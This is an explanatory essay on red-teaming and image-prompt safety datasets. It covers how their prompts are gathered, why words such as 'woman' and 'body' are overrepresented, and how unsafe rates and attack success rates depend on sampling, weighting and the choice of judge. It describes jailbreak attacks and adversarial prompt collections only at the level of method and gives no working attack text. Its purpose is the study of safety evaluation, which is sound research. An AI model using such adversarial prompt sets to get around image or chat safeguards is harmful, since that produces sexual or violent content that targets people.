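# Gendered and Body-Related Words in Red-Teaming and Image-Prompt Datasets, and What They Do to Safety Evaluation

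## What are these datasets, and how does a safety score come out of them?

A red-teaming dataset is a collection of prompts that researchers use to test whether an AI model will produce harmful output. Some test chatbots. Others, called image-prompt datasets, contain text prompts that test whether image generators will produce violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures. The public usually sees the result as a percentage, which people use to compare models.

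Some words and subjects appear far more often than others in these datasets. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pooled 119,561 prompts from eight open datasets for image safety. About 49% of the prompts concerned sexual content, and the word "woman" made up 3.16% of the text. Women may be this prominent because harmful images mostly hurt them, because the dataset builders gathered prompts in ways that would bring the word in regardless, or both. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of where the prompts come from and how they are used to produce a published score.

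A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Two examples, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, each have more than 10 million users, according to *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A chat model answers text with text. It is built on a large language model, which has learned from large amounts of text how to generate, translate or summarise it. Much of the training data for both comes from the internet and includes pornography and abuse, so developers add safeguards. They clean the training data, train the model further to avoid harmful output, or put filters around it. A filter can check the prompt before it reaches the model or check the image afterwards. The simplest filters compare the prompt with a list of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, programs that have learned from labelled examples to sort safe material from unsafe.

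*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "red team" from military war games, in which one group played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, to cybersecurity. In AI, red teaming means systematically searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. A dataset of such inputs lets other people repeat the search on another model.

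A jailbreak prompt is meant to make a model do what its safety training or filters should prevent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a jailbreak attack as starting from a base prompt, which is a plain request for something harmful, and then altering that prompt or the system's settings to make the system comply. Red-teaming datasets contain base prompts, altered prompts or both. Bavalatti and colleagues classified about a quarter of their pooled prompts as benign, meaning that the prompt did not explicitly ask for a harmful image. Many of these came from datasets whose makers had disguised the request or wanted to see whether a harmful image would appear anyway.

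### Where the prompts come from

Prompts for image-safety tests have five main origins:

- Archives of user prompts: researchers search websites where people have posted their own prompts, as the makers of the I2P dataset did.
- Captions of existing images: a captioning program describes explicit pictures, and the descriptions become the prompts (SafeGenExplicit56k).
- Text generated by a language model: researchers choose a list of unsafe concepts and have the model write prompts for each (LatentGuardCoPro).
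- Crowdsourced writing: members of the public compete to find prompts that produce harmful or biased images (Adversarial Nibbler).
- Modification of older datasets: researchers take existing prompts and rewrite, filter or disguise them.

Real datasets often mix these. For T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues took prompts on pornography, violence and disturbing content from earlier datasets. They also collected images that infringe copyright, had OpenAI's GPT-4o model write matching prompts, and used it to compose prompts about illegal activities. That gave them 12,251 prompts. GPT-4o then polished the wording, and the team removed near-duplicates and prompts that failed to produce the intended content in two image models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which left 6,432.

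Because that last filter selected prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, it will tend to make those two models look worse than the rest. They rank first and third for risk among the benchmark's eight models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the newer models' high scores to their greater skill at following instructions, which may well be right, but the ranking alone is not enough to separate the two explanations.

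People who reuse a dataset often keep the choices its creators made. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners about datasets for chat models, and ten had reused existing datasets. They generally kept the definitions of harm along with the prompts, and some complained that many entries were the same request in slightly different words. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 reused an existing list of risks, while only five developed their own definition of harm. If an early dataset leans towards one subject or one kind of victim, later datasets built from it can lean the same way without anyone having decided that they should.

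Developers also use the same datasets both to train filters and to test them, which Bavalatti and colleagues call a dual role. A classifier trained on labelled prompts learns whatever distinguishes the unsafe ones, so if "woman" occurs mostly in prompts labelled "unsafe", the word itself can help trigger a block. A test with the same imbalance will not expose this mistake and may even raise the classifier's score, since blocking every prompt that mentions a woman catches many of the harmful ones. Only harmless prompts about women would reveal the problem, and according to *InGuard* (2026), a paper on image-model safeguards, most image-safety benchmarks release only risky prompts.

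### From prompt to score

Chouldechova and colleagues describe how a prompt leads to a score, using notation that works for both images and text. A system L, with particular settings, takes a prompt P and returns a response R = L(P). A judge J, which may be a person or a program, scores the response 1 if it counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. The average of these scores over all the prompts is the unsafe rate. Researchers working on chat models usually call it the attack success rate, and Zhang and colleagues call their version the risk ratio.

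A filter may sit between the prompt and the output. If it stops the request, there is no harmful output for the judge to mark. A score for a bare model therefore measures something different from a score for a finished product with its filters switched on. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model together with components such as a chat interface or content filters.

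Safeguards do not always lower the unsafe rate. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tests an earlier safeguard, SAFREE, on two image models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, SAFREE lowered the overall unsafe rate from 77.79% of prompts to 67.00%, but on FLUX.1 Dev it raised the rate from 53.97% to 61.34%. These numbers deserve some caution because they come from a paper that presents a rival method, but the direction of the change did depend on the model.

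The score also depends on whether testers count images or prompts. An image model gives different pictures for the same prompt on different tries, so testers generate several. Zhang and colleagues made two images per prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if their detector flagged at least one. Suppose each image has a one-in-four chance of being unsafe, independently of the other. The unsafe rate for the same pictures is then 25% by image and about 44% by prompt (1 − 0.75 × 0.75). The gap can be larger in practice. In the safety-steering paper, the 53.97% for FLUX.1 Dev without a safeguard is counted by prompt, and the rate by image is 24.74%.

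The last step is to judge whether each response is harmful, and the results vary with the judge. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 51.3% used a classifier, 46.1% asked a language model to act as judge, 18.4% searched the response for refusal phrases and 17.1% used human annotators (many papers combined several methods). To see how much the choice matters, the team ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, which two older open chat models had given to one automatic jailbreak method. One of the researchers read the responses and found harmful output in 4.2% of those from Llama 2 and 5.0% of those from Llama 3, which is no real difference. Across the evaluators, the rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

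Two of the evaluators ranked the two models in opposite order. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark scored Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, where higher is worse, though that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Much of the second gap came from refusals. The tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human reader did not count, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It scored each response without looking at the request, so a refusal could be flagged for mentioning a bomb. Individual words can therefore affect a safety score when responses are evaluated, as well as when prompts are chosen. The human labels come from a single annotator, and Wan and colleagues do not present them as the truth, but a refusal to help build a weapon is fairly easy to label.

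When a judge rates on a scale, someone also has to choose which scores count as unsafe. For one set of 1-to-5 ratings in the same experiment, the unsafe rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only 5s did.

The last step is to add things up. Say a dataset has N prompts in several harm categories, and each prompt belongs to one category only. Category c has n_c prompts, of which k_c lead to output that the judge calls unsafe. The total score S is the number of unsafe results divided by N. Grouping the results by category gives

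S = Σ (n_c / N) × (k_c / n_c) = Σ w_c × u_c

where w_c is the share of the dataset's prompts that fall in category c, u_c is the unsafe rate within that category, and the sum runs over all the categories. The shares matter because a model that fails on 20% of sexual prompts and 80% of all others scores 50% on a dataset split evenly between the two, and 74% on a dataset where sexual prompts are only a tenth, with no change to the model at all.

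A benchmark can also set the weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues report an average in which each of their 14 categories counts equally, however many prompts it has. On that average the image models PixArt and Stable Diffusion 1.4 come out almost level, at 0.774 and 0.790. Yet on explicit sexual content PixArt has an unsafe rate of 0.208 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 one of 0.976. PixArt does worse in several other categories, and the differences nearly cancel. (Some prompts in the dataset carry more than one label. A tester who wants to use the formula on such data has to decide how to divide those prompts between categories, or the shares will add up to more than one.)

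Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way to think about what the weights should be. They treat the unsafe rate as an estimate of something beyond the dataset, just as a survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for patients outside the trial. To define what they are estimating, testers need a criterion for harm and a "goal distribution", which sets out how often each kind of harmful request comes up in the situation of interest. The shares in the dataset stand in for that distribution. If testers never state a goal distribution, S still correctly describes what happened with those prompts, but it is hard to say what else it describes.

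### Skew, artefacts and real harm

The same point applies to single words. In an invented example, a company wants to know whether its recipe assistant gives dangerous advice, so an engineer collects 1,000 food-safety prompts from an online forum. The word "grandmother" makes up 1% of the text in these prompts, but 0.05% of the text in a large sample of ordinary recipe questions. This is a lexical skew, meaning that a word is much more frequent in the dataset than in a stated comparison text.

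Suppose also that 300 of the prompts describe an older woman at the stove and that, according to a survey, older women do about a tenth of home cooking. This is a demographic skew, which means that a dataset mentions or depicts a group of people much more often than expected from a stated comparison population. Demographic skew and skewed wording often occur together, but not always. A prompt can describe somebody's nan without containing the word "grandmother", and "my grandmother's jam recipe" may involve no older woman in the kitchen.

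Neither figure shows why the word is there. Perhaps the forum runs a weekly thread on family recipes where every post opens with a stock line about a grandmother. The word's frequency is then a construction artefact, a regularity that comes from how someone collected, generated, filtered or labelled the data and is unrelated to the harm the data should represent. Data from another forum would not show it. Or perhaps public-health records, which the engineer never looked at, show that inherited recipes for home preserving cause more food poisoning than printed ones. The word then reflects a real harm pattern, because independent evidence about actual victims shows the same regularity.

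Both could be true. The stock line might account for most of the 1%, and the preserving recipes for a smaller part that would turn up on any forum. If so, an engineer who deleted every prompt containing "grandmother" would remove a real hazard along with the nuisance, but keeping them all would mean testing the assistant largely on the habits of one discussion thread.

Skew also depends on the comparison. "Grandmother" is twenty times as frequent in the prompts as in ordinary recipe questions, but it isn't skewed relative to the forum's other posts if they use the word just as often. The first comparison measures how the prompts differ from what most cooks ask, and the second tests whether the engineer picked unusual posts from the forum. The 3.16% for "woman" in the pooled image datasets is so far only a frequency. It would look very high beside newspaper text and much less so beside captions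 of photographs of people, and neither comparison would settle how often women are the targets of harmful images.

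## Which words and which people are overrepresented, and by how much?

The 3.16% figure for "woman" comes from eight datasets of very unequal size. SafeGenExplicit56k contributes 55,993 prompts and LatentGuardCoPro 46,072, together 85% of the 119,561 that Bavalatti and colleagues pooled. ART, I2P and P4D have roughly 4,500 to 6,600 each, and Adversarial Nibbler, MMA Diffusion and SneakyPrompt have fewer than a thousand each. Percentages for the whole pool therefore mostly reflect the two largest datasets, and the largest consists of captions for explicit pictures.

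Sexual content accounts for 49% of the pooled prompts, and no other kind of harm exceeds 7.72%. The pool has 56,227 sexual prompts and 3,790 about violence and extremism, or about fifteen to one. But one dataset, SafeGenExplicit56k, is almost as big as the entire sexual category, and fewer than 10% of its prompts are benign. If nine-tenths of them are sexual, the other seven datasets together contain fewer than 6,000 sexual prompts, and pooling only those seven would lower the sexual share from 49% to about a tenth. "Woman" would probably become less frequent too, since Bavalatti and colleagues attribute its frequency partly to the datasets that focus on sexual content.

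They also divided the sexual prompts into four groups: 40,322 for adult content, 9,222 for non-consensual nudity, 4,899 for erotic content and 1,784 for monetised content. About one in six sexual prompts is therefore labelled as non-consensual nudity, the group that most clearly involves a victim. This proportion is uncertain because they did not check these labels by hand.

The review's table of languages adds up to 114,841 prompts, about 4,700 fewer than the full pool of 119,561. Both the 49% for sexual content and the 98.4% for English fit the smaller total. As shares of the full pool, they would be 47% and 94.5%. Duplicates may explain the gap, since P4D and I2P have almost identical scores on every measure of variety in the review, as they would if they shared most of their prompts. The share of English may even be too low. The second most common language was supposedly Swahili, with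 636 prompts against 267 for French, but the pool contains many strings of gibberish, which a language detector would still label as some language.

### What the word counts leave out

The ten most common words in the pool make up 11.14% of the total, which Bavalatti and colleagues read as a sign that the prompts lack variety. In ordinary English, though, "the" alone accounts for about one word in twenty, and a few other short words would easily take the top ten past 11%. Either the prompts rarely use such words or the team removed them before counting. The most common two-word sequences in the review suggest removal, since they include "laying bed", "bait switch" and "invasion privacy", which look like "laying in bed", "bait and switch" and "invasion of privacy" without the connecting words.

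The 3.16% for "woman" is probably its share of the words left after connecting words were removed. If connecting words made up two-fifths of the original text, "woman" would account for 1.9% of all the words. That is still a lot, but comparing 3.16% with a frequency from a normal word count would overstate the ratio by two-thirds. Standard lists of words to remove also contain "she", "her", "he" and "his", so the cleaning may have removed some of the best evidence about gender in the prompts.

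Other charts in the review show a leading word for each dataset, and "woman", "body", "man" and "art" stand out. The team avoided repeating words in these charts. When several datasets had the same most common word, one kept it and the others were given their next most frequent word. For example, if "woman" were the most common word in three datasets, the chart would show "woman" for one and the second most common words, such as "man" and "art", for the other two. A reader would wrongly conclude that the three datasets have different most common words. Bavalatti and colleagues also used this method for their charts of harm categories and two-word sequences.

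Word counts also show indirectly which people appear. Actors' names are among the most common two-word sequences, at 0.3% of the total. Searching directly for gendered terms gives a better clue about women and men in general. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found nearly twice as many references to women and girls as to men and boys in 1,000 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a dataset unrelated to the captions of explicit pictures.

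### How far to trust the harm labels

The original datasets labelled harms inconsistently, so Bavalatti and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, relabel every prompt using 18 categories. Sixteen came from AIR 2024, a classification of AI risks based on government regulations and company policies, and the team added "benign" and "harmful – other".

The team then checked 1,316 of the labels by hand. It estimated that 96% of the "sexual content" labels were correct, as were 89% of the "benign" labels, 77% of those for violence and extremism, 75% of those for hate and 39% of those for "fundamental rights". Most of the rarer categories had only about 30 prompts in the check, so their estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for fundamental rights runs from 24% to 56%.

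This check measures how often prompts labelled as sexual really were sexual, but not how many sexual prompts the model put in other categories. The benign category has about 29,000 prompts, and an error rate of 11% means that some 3,200 of them belong elsewhere. Even if all of those were sexual, the sexual share of the pool would rise by less than three percentage points. But a few hundred mislabelled prompts could double a rare category, so any ranking of the rarer harms is much less reliable than the finding that sexual content far outnumbers everything else.

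Each prompt also got only one label, and most prompts that the original creators had filed under discrimination or bias ended up under sexual content. Both labels could be right, because a request for a sexualised picture of women from one ethnic group would fit either. But such a prompt is now left out of the count for discrimination, which Bavalatti and colleagues list among the harms with too little coverage.

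### Are the sexual prompts unusually repetitive?

To measure variety in wording, Bavalatti and colleagues counted n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The distinctness score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. "A woman reading a book in a garden" has eight words, six of them different, so it scores 0.75 for single words. Its seven two-word sequences are all different, so it scores 1 for those. The score can also be calculated for all the prompts in a category together.

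For variety in meaning, the team used a language model that turns each prompt into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two vectors a and b is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, so that the model finds no similarity between the prompts. The team averaged this distance over pairs of prompts.

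| Category or dataset | Prompts | Single words | Two-word sequences | Three-word sequences | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 56,227 | 0.012 | 0.249 | 0.487 | 0.599 |
| Benign | about 29,000 | 0.062 | 0.400 | 0.652 | 0.918 |
| Hate and toxicity | 8,660 | 0.100 | 0.455 | 0.702 | 0.860 |
| Violence and extremism | 3,790 | 0.145 | 0.521 | 0.726 | 0.829 |
| Manipulation | 91 | 0.445 | 0.781 | 0.887 | 0.731 |
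| SafeGenExplicit56k | 55,993 | 0.010 | 0.244 | 0.482 | 0.586 |
| LatentGuardCoPro | 46,072 | 0.036 | 0.330 | 0.626 | 0.913 |

Sexual content has the lowest diversity scores of any harm category on all four measures. However, the n-gram scores fall as a dataset grows, regardless of content, because new prompts increasingly repeat words and phrases that have already appeared. This at least partly explains why manipulation, with only 91 prompts, looks so varied.

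Sexual content has about fifteen times as many prompts as violence and extremism, and its single-word score is about a twelfth as high. Under Heaps' law, a rule of thumb, the number of different words in a text grows roughly with the square root of its length. If the prompts in both categories were equally long, size alone would produce a fourfold gap, and actual repetition would have to account for the remaining factor of three. This rough estimate suggests that both size and repetition contribute to the gap.

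Bavalatti and colleagues argue that size alone can't explain why the sexual prompts are repetitive. The score falls as a dataset grows, yet the whole pool, which is twice as large as the sexual category, scores higher on single words (0.0155 against 0.0117). SafeGenExplicit56k and LatentGuardCoPro also support this argument, because they are close in size but SafeGenExplicit56k's single-word score is only about a quarter of LatentGuardCoPro's. The comparison is imperfect because the score depends on the number of words rather than the number of prompts. Prompt lengths in the pool cluster around 12 and 45 words, so two datasets with equally many prompts can differ nearly fourfold in text.

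Average cosine distance has no such built-in tendency to shrink, but a low value can reflect either repetition or a narrow subject. Prompts about one topic will be closer together than prompts about ten, however inventive the writing. MMA Diffusion is an extreme case because it was designed to vary the wording while keeping the meaning much the same. 99.7% of its three-word sequences are distinct, yet its average cosine distance of 0.652 is the second lowest of the eight datasets.

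### How to measure overrepresentation

Bavalatti and colleagues call the frequency of "woman" disproportionate, but they do not compare it with any other text. A log-odds ratio would measure the difference. A word with share p has odds of p / (1 − p), so the odds of "woman" in the prompts are 0.0316 / 0.9684, or 0.0326. If the word made up 0.5% (an invented figure) of a comparison text cleaned the same way, its odds there would be 0.005 / 0.995, or 0.0050. The ratio of the two odds would be about 6.5, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds ratio, about 1.87. A word equally frequent in both texts scores 0, and one just as strongly underrepresented in the prompts scores −1.87.

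Subtracting one group's percentage for a word from the other's is simpler, but it favours very common words, because their shares vary most by chance. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) tried this on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000, to find the words that set Democrats and Republicans apart. "To" topped the Democratic list and "the" topped the Republican one. Removing common words beforehand would have deleted "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. The plain log-odds ratio instead favoured obscure words such as "bankruptcy", and gave an infinite score to any word that only one party had used.

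Monroe and colleagues solved this by adding a small number to every count and then taking account of chance. Let y_A be the number of times a word appears in the prompts and n_A the total number of words there, with y_B and n_B for the comparison text. The number added for the word is α, and α₀ is the sum of these additions over the whole vocabulary. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

δ = log[(y_A + α) / (n_A + α₀ − y_A − α)] − log[(y_B + α) / (n_B + α₀ − y_B − α)]

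The additions act as extra counts for each word, so no word has a count of zero. The variance of δ is approximately 1 / (y_A + α) + 1 / (y_B + α), which is large for rare words. Dividing δ by the square root of its variance gives a z-score, which measures how large the difference is relative to the variation expected by chance.

With the invented baseline and a million words of each text, "woman" appears 31,600 times in the prompts and 5,000 times in the comparison text, which gives it a δ of 1.87 and a z-score of about 123. If α is 0.5, a word that appears six times in the prompts and never in the comparison text has a higher δ than "woman", about 2.56. But its z-score is only about 1.75, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the six appearances may well be due to chance.

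The additions can also reflect ordinary usage. Monroe and colleagues made them proportional to each word's frequency in Senate speeches on all topics. This pulled the scores towards zero, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced "the" and "of" among the top 20 Republican words. For image prompts, a large collection of everyday prompts could supply the frequencies.

Z-scores grow with the amount of text, so even trivial differences pass the threshold in a pool of this size. An analyst who sees a z-score of 123 also needs δ to tell how big the difference is. The z-scores are also too high because the formula treats each word as an independent draw, while captions from the same program repeat whole phrases. Even "araffe", a meaningless string that occurs nearly 3,000 times in SafeGenExplicit56k, would score very high on both z and δ.

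Another option is to count how many prompts contain a word instead of how many times the word appears. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), which compares human writing with versions edited by ChatGPT, uses the share of documents containing a word because it studies how widely people use the word, not how often. With this method, a 45-word image prompt that mentions a woman three times would count once.

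An analyst should also check whether the skew occurs in more than one dataset. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates each word's z-score on two benchmarks and ranks words by their lower score, so a word ranks high only if it is distinctive on both. The same calculation on the eight image datasets would show whether "woman" is overrepresented in all of them or mainly in SafeGenExplicit56k.

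The choice of comparison text can matter more than any of these refinements. If "woman" made up 2% of the words in a set of photo captions, the log-odds ratio would drop from 1.87 to 0.47. If it made up 0.05% of a technical text, the ratio would rise to 4.18. General-purpose text can also be skewed. According to *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), female nouns and pronouns outnumber male ones in Dolci-Instruct-SFT, a dataset for training chat models to follow instructions. That paper counts a long list of words, including "she", "mother", "wife" and "lady", alongside their male counterparts. Counting such a list in both the prompts and the comparison text would give a much better picture of which people appear than counting "woman" alone.

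### Text datasets look different

AdvBench and HarmBench, the best-known benchmarks for chat models, have a different vocabulary. Their most common words and phrases are about stealing, hacking and step-by-step instructions (Golchin and Wetter, *Intent Laundering*, 2026).

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset allows a more direct comparison. Crowdworkers asked a chat model for help or advice in one part and tried to provoke harmful replies in the other, the red-teaming part. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that many entries in the helpful part were about food, while slurs and words about crime were more typical of the red-teaming part. Of 50 terms for groups of people, "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming part, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpful part. The clearest examples of demographic skew that the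 paper discusses concern religion.

Chehbouni and colleagues also sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten topics. Sexual content was one of them, beside racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, privacy, violence, drugs and a group of irrelevant prompts. (The topics need not be equal in size, so this does not mean that a tenth of the prompts were sexual.)

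Jailbreak prompts for chat models often mention the chatbot itself. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) lists the 20 most common keywords in one collection. "ChatGPT" comes first, with 237 appearances, followed by "AI" with 133 and "OpenAI" with 107. None of the 20 refers to gender or the body, and the closest are "vulgar" and "profanity". But the program that produced the list selects the words that best represent what a text is about, so if most of a prompt describes how the chatbot should behave, the program could easily leave out the word "woman" in the request at the end.

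Published counts of gendered and body-related words in text red-teaming datasets from 2024 to 2026 are scarce. Harm categories are not much help either. *GenderBench* (2025), a set of tests for gender bias in language models, notes that the safety datasets SafetyBench and BeaverTails contain some material on gender bias but have no separate category for it. Lists of the most common words can also miss gendered words that are overrepresented. A word that makes up 0.1% of a red-teaming dataset and 0.02% of ordinary questions is five times as frequent in the dataset, but it would still be unlikely to be among the 20 most common words there.

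## How do collection methods put these words into the data?

The word "woman" can become overrepresented in a dataset without anyone intending it. The skew can come from the search terms, the pictures behind the captions, the words a language model tends to produce, or a filter applied at the end. To correct the skew, an analyst has to know which of these caused it.

### Searching archives of user prompts

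In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) built I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") to measure how often Stable Diffusion produces offensive or disturbing pictures. They chose seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and wrote search terms for each, such as "bullying", "eating disorder", "nudity" and "theft". In September and October 2022 they searched for these terms on Lexica, a website that stores prompts and images from Stable Diffusion's official Discord server. They collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each term, and 4,703 remained after they removed duplicates.

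The paper mentions 26 search terms but lists 25, none of which refers to a gender. A few, such as "nudity" and "bodily fluids", refer to the body, but the prompts did not have to contain these words because Lexica uses CLIP to compare the search term with the images. CLIP is a model that turns pictures and text into vectors and places a picture close to a description that fits it. A search for "suffering" could therefore return a painting of a martyr even if its prompt contains only the names of a saint and an artist.

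I2P's skew toward women could have arisen in two ways. If Lexica's users mostly made pictures of women, a search for almost anything would return a lot of them. CLIP might also place pictures of women closer to a term such as "humiliation" than similar pictures of men. A random sample of Lexica prompts from the same months would show how much of the skew existed before the search.

Another search by Schramowski and colleagues shows how much explicit content this method can return for a harmless query. They retrieved the 100 images closest to "japanese body" in LAION-2B-en, the collection of over two billion images with English captions that Stable Diffusion was trained on. About 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. The query contains no words for nudity or women, but the team links the result to sexualised portrayals of Asian women on the English-speaking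 internet. These figures are for LAION, not I2P, but both searches rank images by their CLIP similarity to a phrase.

The search also limited the size of I2P's categories. The printed list has one search term for hate and four for each of the other categories, so hate could supply at most 250 prompts and the others at most 1,000 each, however often Lexica's users asked for such images. The searches for sexual content produced no more than about 21% of the dataset. If "woman" is frequent in I2P, those searches can explain only part of it.

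The I2P team published the dataset with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made. In it, the team says that the dataset does not identify groups of people, for example by age or gender. Asked whether the dataset relates to people at all, the team answered once that a few prompts contain the names of real people and once "No". Anyone who wants to know how many prompts mention women has to count them. The datasheet also reports no apparent correlation between frequent words and inappropriate images, but it gives no figures for individual words. An automatic scoring tool rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

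Cai, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical-Lens*, also used Lexica, but they describe matching keywords and phrases against the prompts themselves. They found just over 1,100 matches and selected 983 malicious ones by hand for the Tox1K dataset. The 100 worst became Tox100. Because they kept almost nine in ten matches, the keywords largely determined the topics in Tox1K.

If a search matches text, every prompt it finds contains the search term. Any gendered or body-related term on the Tox1K keyword list (in the paper's supplementary notes) would therefore be frequent in the dataset because of how the prompts were collected. An analyst can correct for this by counting the word only in prompts that other terms retrieved. This correction would do little for I2P, whose prompts need not contain the search terms.

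Cai and colleagues also built a set of 1,014 images to train a classifier, mostly by selecting prompts from Lexica and generating images from them. They looked for five kinds of problem, including public figures (440 images), political sensitivity (273) and nudity (18). These counts don't show that celebrities and politicians are the main subject of harmful images, and the large share of sexual prompts in other datasets should be read with the same caution.

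Researchers who study abusive language ran into this problem earlier. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, traced topic bias in such datasets to keyword sampling. If a team collects abusive posts by searching for arguments about a television cooking contest, most of the abuse in the dataset will concern cooking. A classifier may then learn to treat "oven" as a sign of abuse, even though the two are linked only because of the search.

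### Captioning explicit pictures

The prompts in SafeGenExplicit56k are captions generated from explicit images. According to Bavalatti and colleagues, the dataset's makers used BLIP2, a captioning model, and CLIP to produce several candidate captions for each image, then kept the one that CLIP scored as the best match. Users may therefore never have typed these prompts.

Captions describe what is visible, so a captioner that sees a woman will usually write "woman", while someone who wants a picture of a particular actress may type only her name. After connecting words are removed, one mention of "woman" makes up 10% of a caption with ten words left and 3.3% of a caption with thirty left. The second figure is about the same as the word's share in the whole pool. The word can therefore become very common even if no caption mentions gender more than once, as long as most of the pictures show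 women.

Choosing between candidate captions by CLIP score may raise the share of these words further. "A woman lying on a bed" will probably match a picture better than "a person in a room" because it is more specific, as will captions that mention clothes or parts of the body. Measuring any such effect would require the rejected captions.

The most important question is who appears in the pictures. Bavalatti and colleagues describe them as real-world instances of sexual exposure, but don't report where the pictures came from or how many show women. If the source was a pornography site aimed at heterosexual men, the word count would largely reflect what that site published, which may be quite different from what people ask an image model to make.

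A researcher with access to the pictures could label a random sample of a few hundred by hand to see how much of the skew comes from the source and how much from the captioner. If 80% of the pictures show a woman and 80% of their captions mention one, the skew comes from the choice of pictures. If 95% of the captions mention one instead, the captioner or the CLIP score has added to the skew.

The captioner also left a more obvious trace, the string "araffe". It appears nearly 3,000 times, or in about one caption in nineteen if no caption contains it twice. In both examples that Bavalatti and colleagues quote, a variant of the string comes directly before a word for a woman. Real users have no reason to type "araffe", so a researcher who finds it in a newer dataset has good reason to suspect that the prompts come from the same captions or a similar captioner.

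A fault in one captioner, which someone ran on 56,000 pictures, is enough to explain "araffe." Bavalatti and colleagues offer a more complex explanation, suggesting that the word may be a sign of model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when AI models train on other models' output. Other wording is harder to attribute. "Laying bed" makes up 0.25% of all two-word sequences in the pool and could well be the captioner's stock phrase, but plenty of people write "laying on a bed" too.

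A nonsense word is useful to an analyst because it can't reflect real harm. If a filter learns from this dataset that "araffe" indicates sexual content, the mistake is easy to see. The filter could learn the same thing about "woman" from the same captions, but that mistake would be much harder to notice because many people would find the association believable.

### Concept lists and templates

LatentGuardCoPro, also known as CoPro, contains prompts that a language model wrote from a list of unsafe concepts, so the list determines each subject's share of the dataset. Bavalatti and colleagues give violence, hate and sexual content as examples of its topics. SafeGenExplicit56k is close to CoPro in size and also serves research on image safety, but its team began with pornography. If about nine-tenths of SafeGenExplicit56k is sexual, the pool's totals imply that sexual prompts make up at most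 13% of CoPro.

A list of neutral concepts can still lead to skewed prompts. A picture of stalking needs a victim, but the concept "stalking" doesn't specify one, so the language model has to add one. If it makes the victim a woman nine times out of ten, the dataset will have a strong gender skew that wasn't in the list. The model might have learned this pattern from crime reports, in which case it reflects something about real victims, or from thrillers. The prompts look the same either way, so we can only distinguish the two with outside evidence about stalking.

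The list can also introduce the skew directly. Suppose a team writes 500 concepts, ten of which mention women, and has the model produce 90 prompts for each. Those ten concepts produce 900 prompts about women. Ten concepts may seem reasonable in a list of 500, but someone writing 900 such prompts by hand would probably wonder whether there were too many.

NSFW-200 is a much smaller set with a narrower subject. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 200 sexually explicit prompts that ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, wrote by following a guideline from a Reddit community. The wording depends on both the model and whoever wrote the guideline. If the guideline's examples all featured women, the model's prompts would probably have featured women too. The SneakyPrompt dataset in the pool may be the same set or a version of it. It also has 200 prompts, and Meng and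 colleagues credit NSFW-200 to the SneakyPrompt paper.

The 200 prompts in NSFW-200 make almost no difference in a pool of 119,561. But Meng and colleagues also use NSFW-200 as a separate benchmark to compare their safeguard with six others, so one Reddit guideline affects every score in that comparison.

Templates are the clearest case of researchers adding a word to the data themselves. To test for ethnic bias, Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 50 prompts, each made up of a country term and the word "body", and Meng and colleagues used a set of the same form. "Body" makes up about half of the words in such a set because the researchers put it in every prompt, so its frequency is not evidence about users or victims.

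Stable Diffusion produced nude images in more than 75% of attempts with "japanese body", compared with an average of 35% across all 50 countries. Every prompt used the same template, so the template can't explain the difference between countries. Even when a word is frequent only because of how researchers built a dataset, the model's response to it can reveal a real fault.

### Asking the public

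Adversarial Nibbler came out of a public competition supported by the data-science website Kaggle and the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons. Participants looked for prompts that make image models produce harmful or biased pictures. Looking for bias encourages prompts about people, because a picture of a nurse or a chief executive can show bias more easily than a picture of a mountain. Gender is also one of the first things a viewer notices in a picture of a person.

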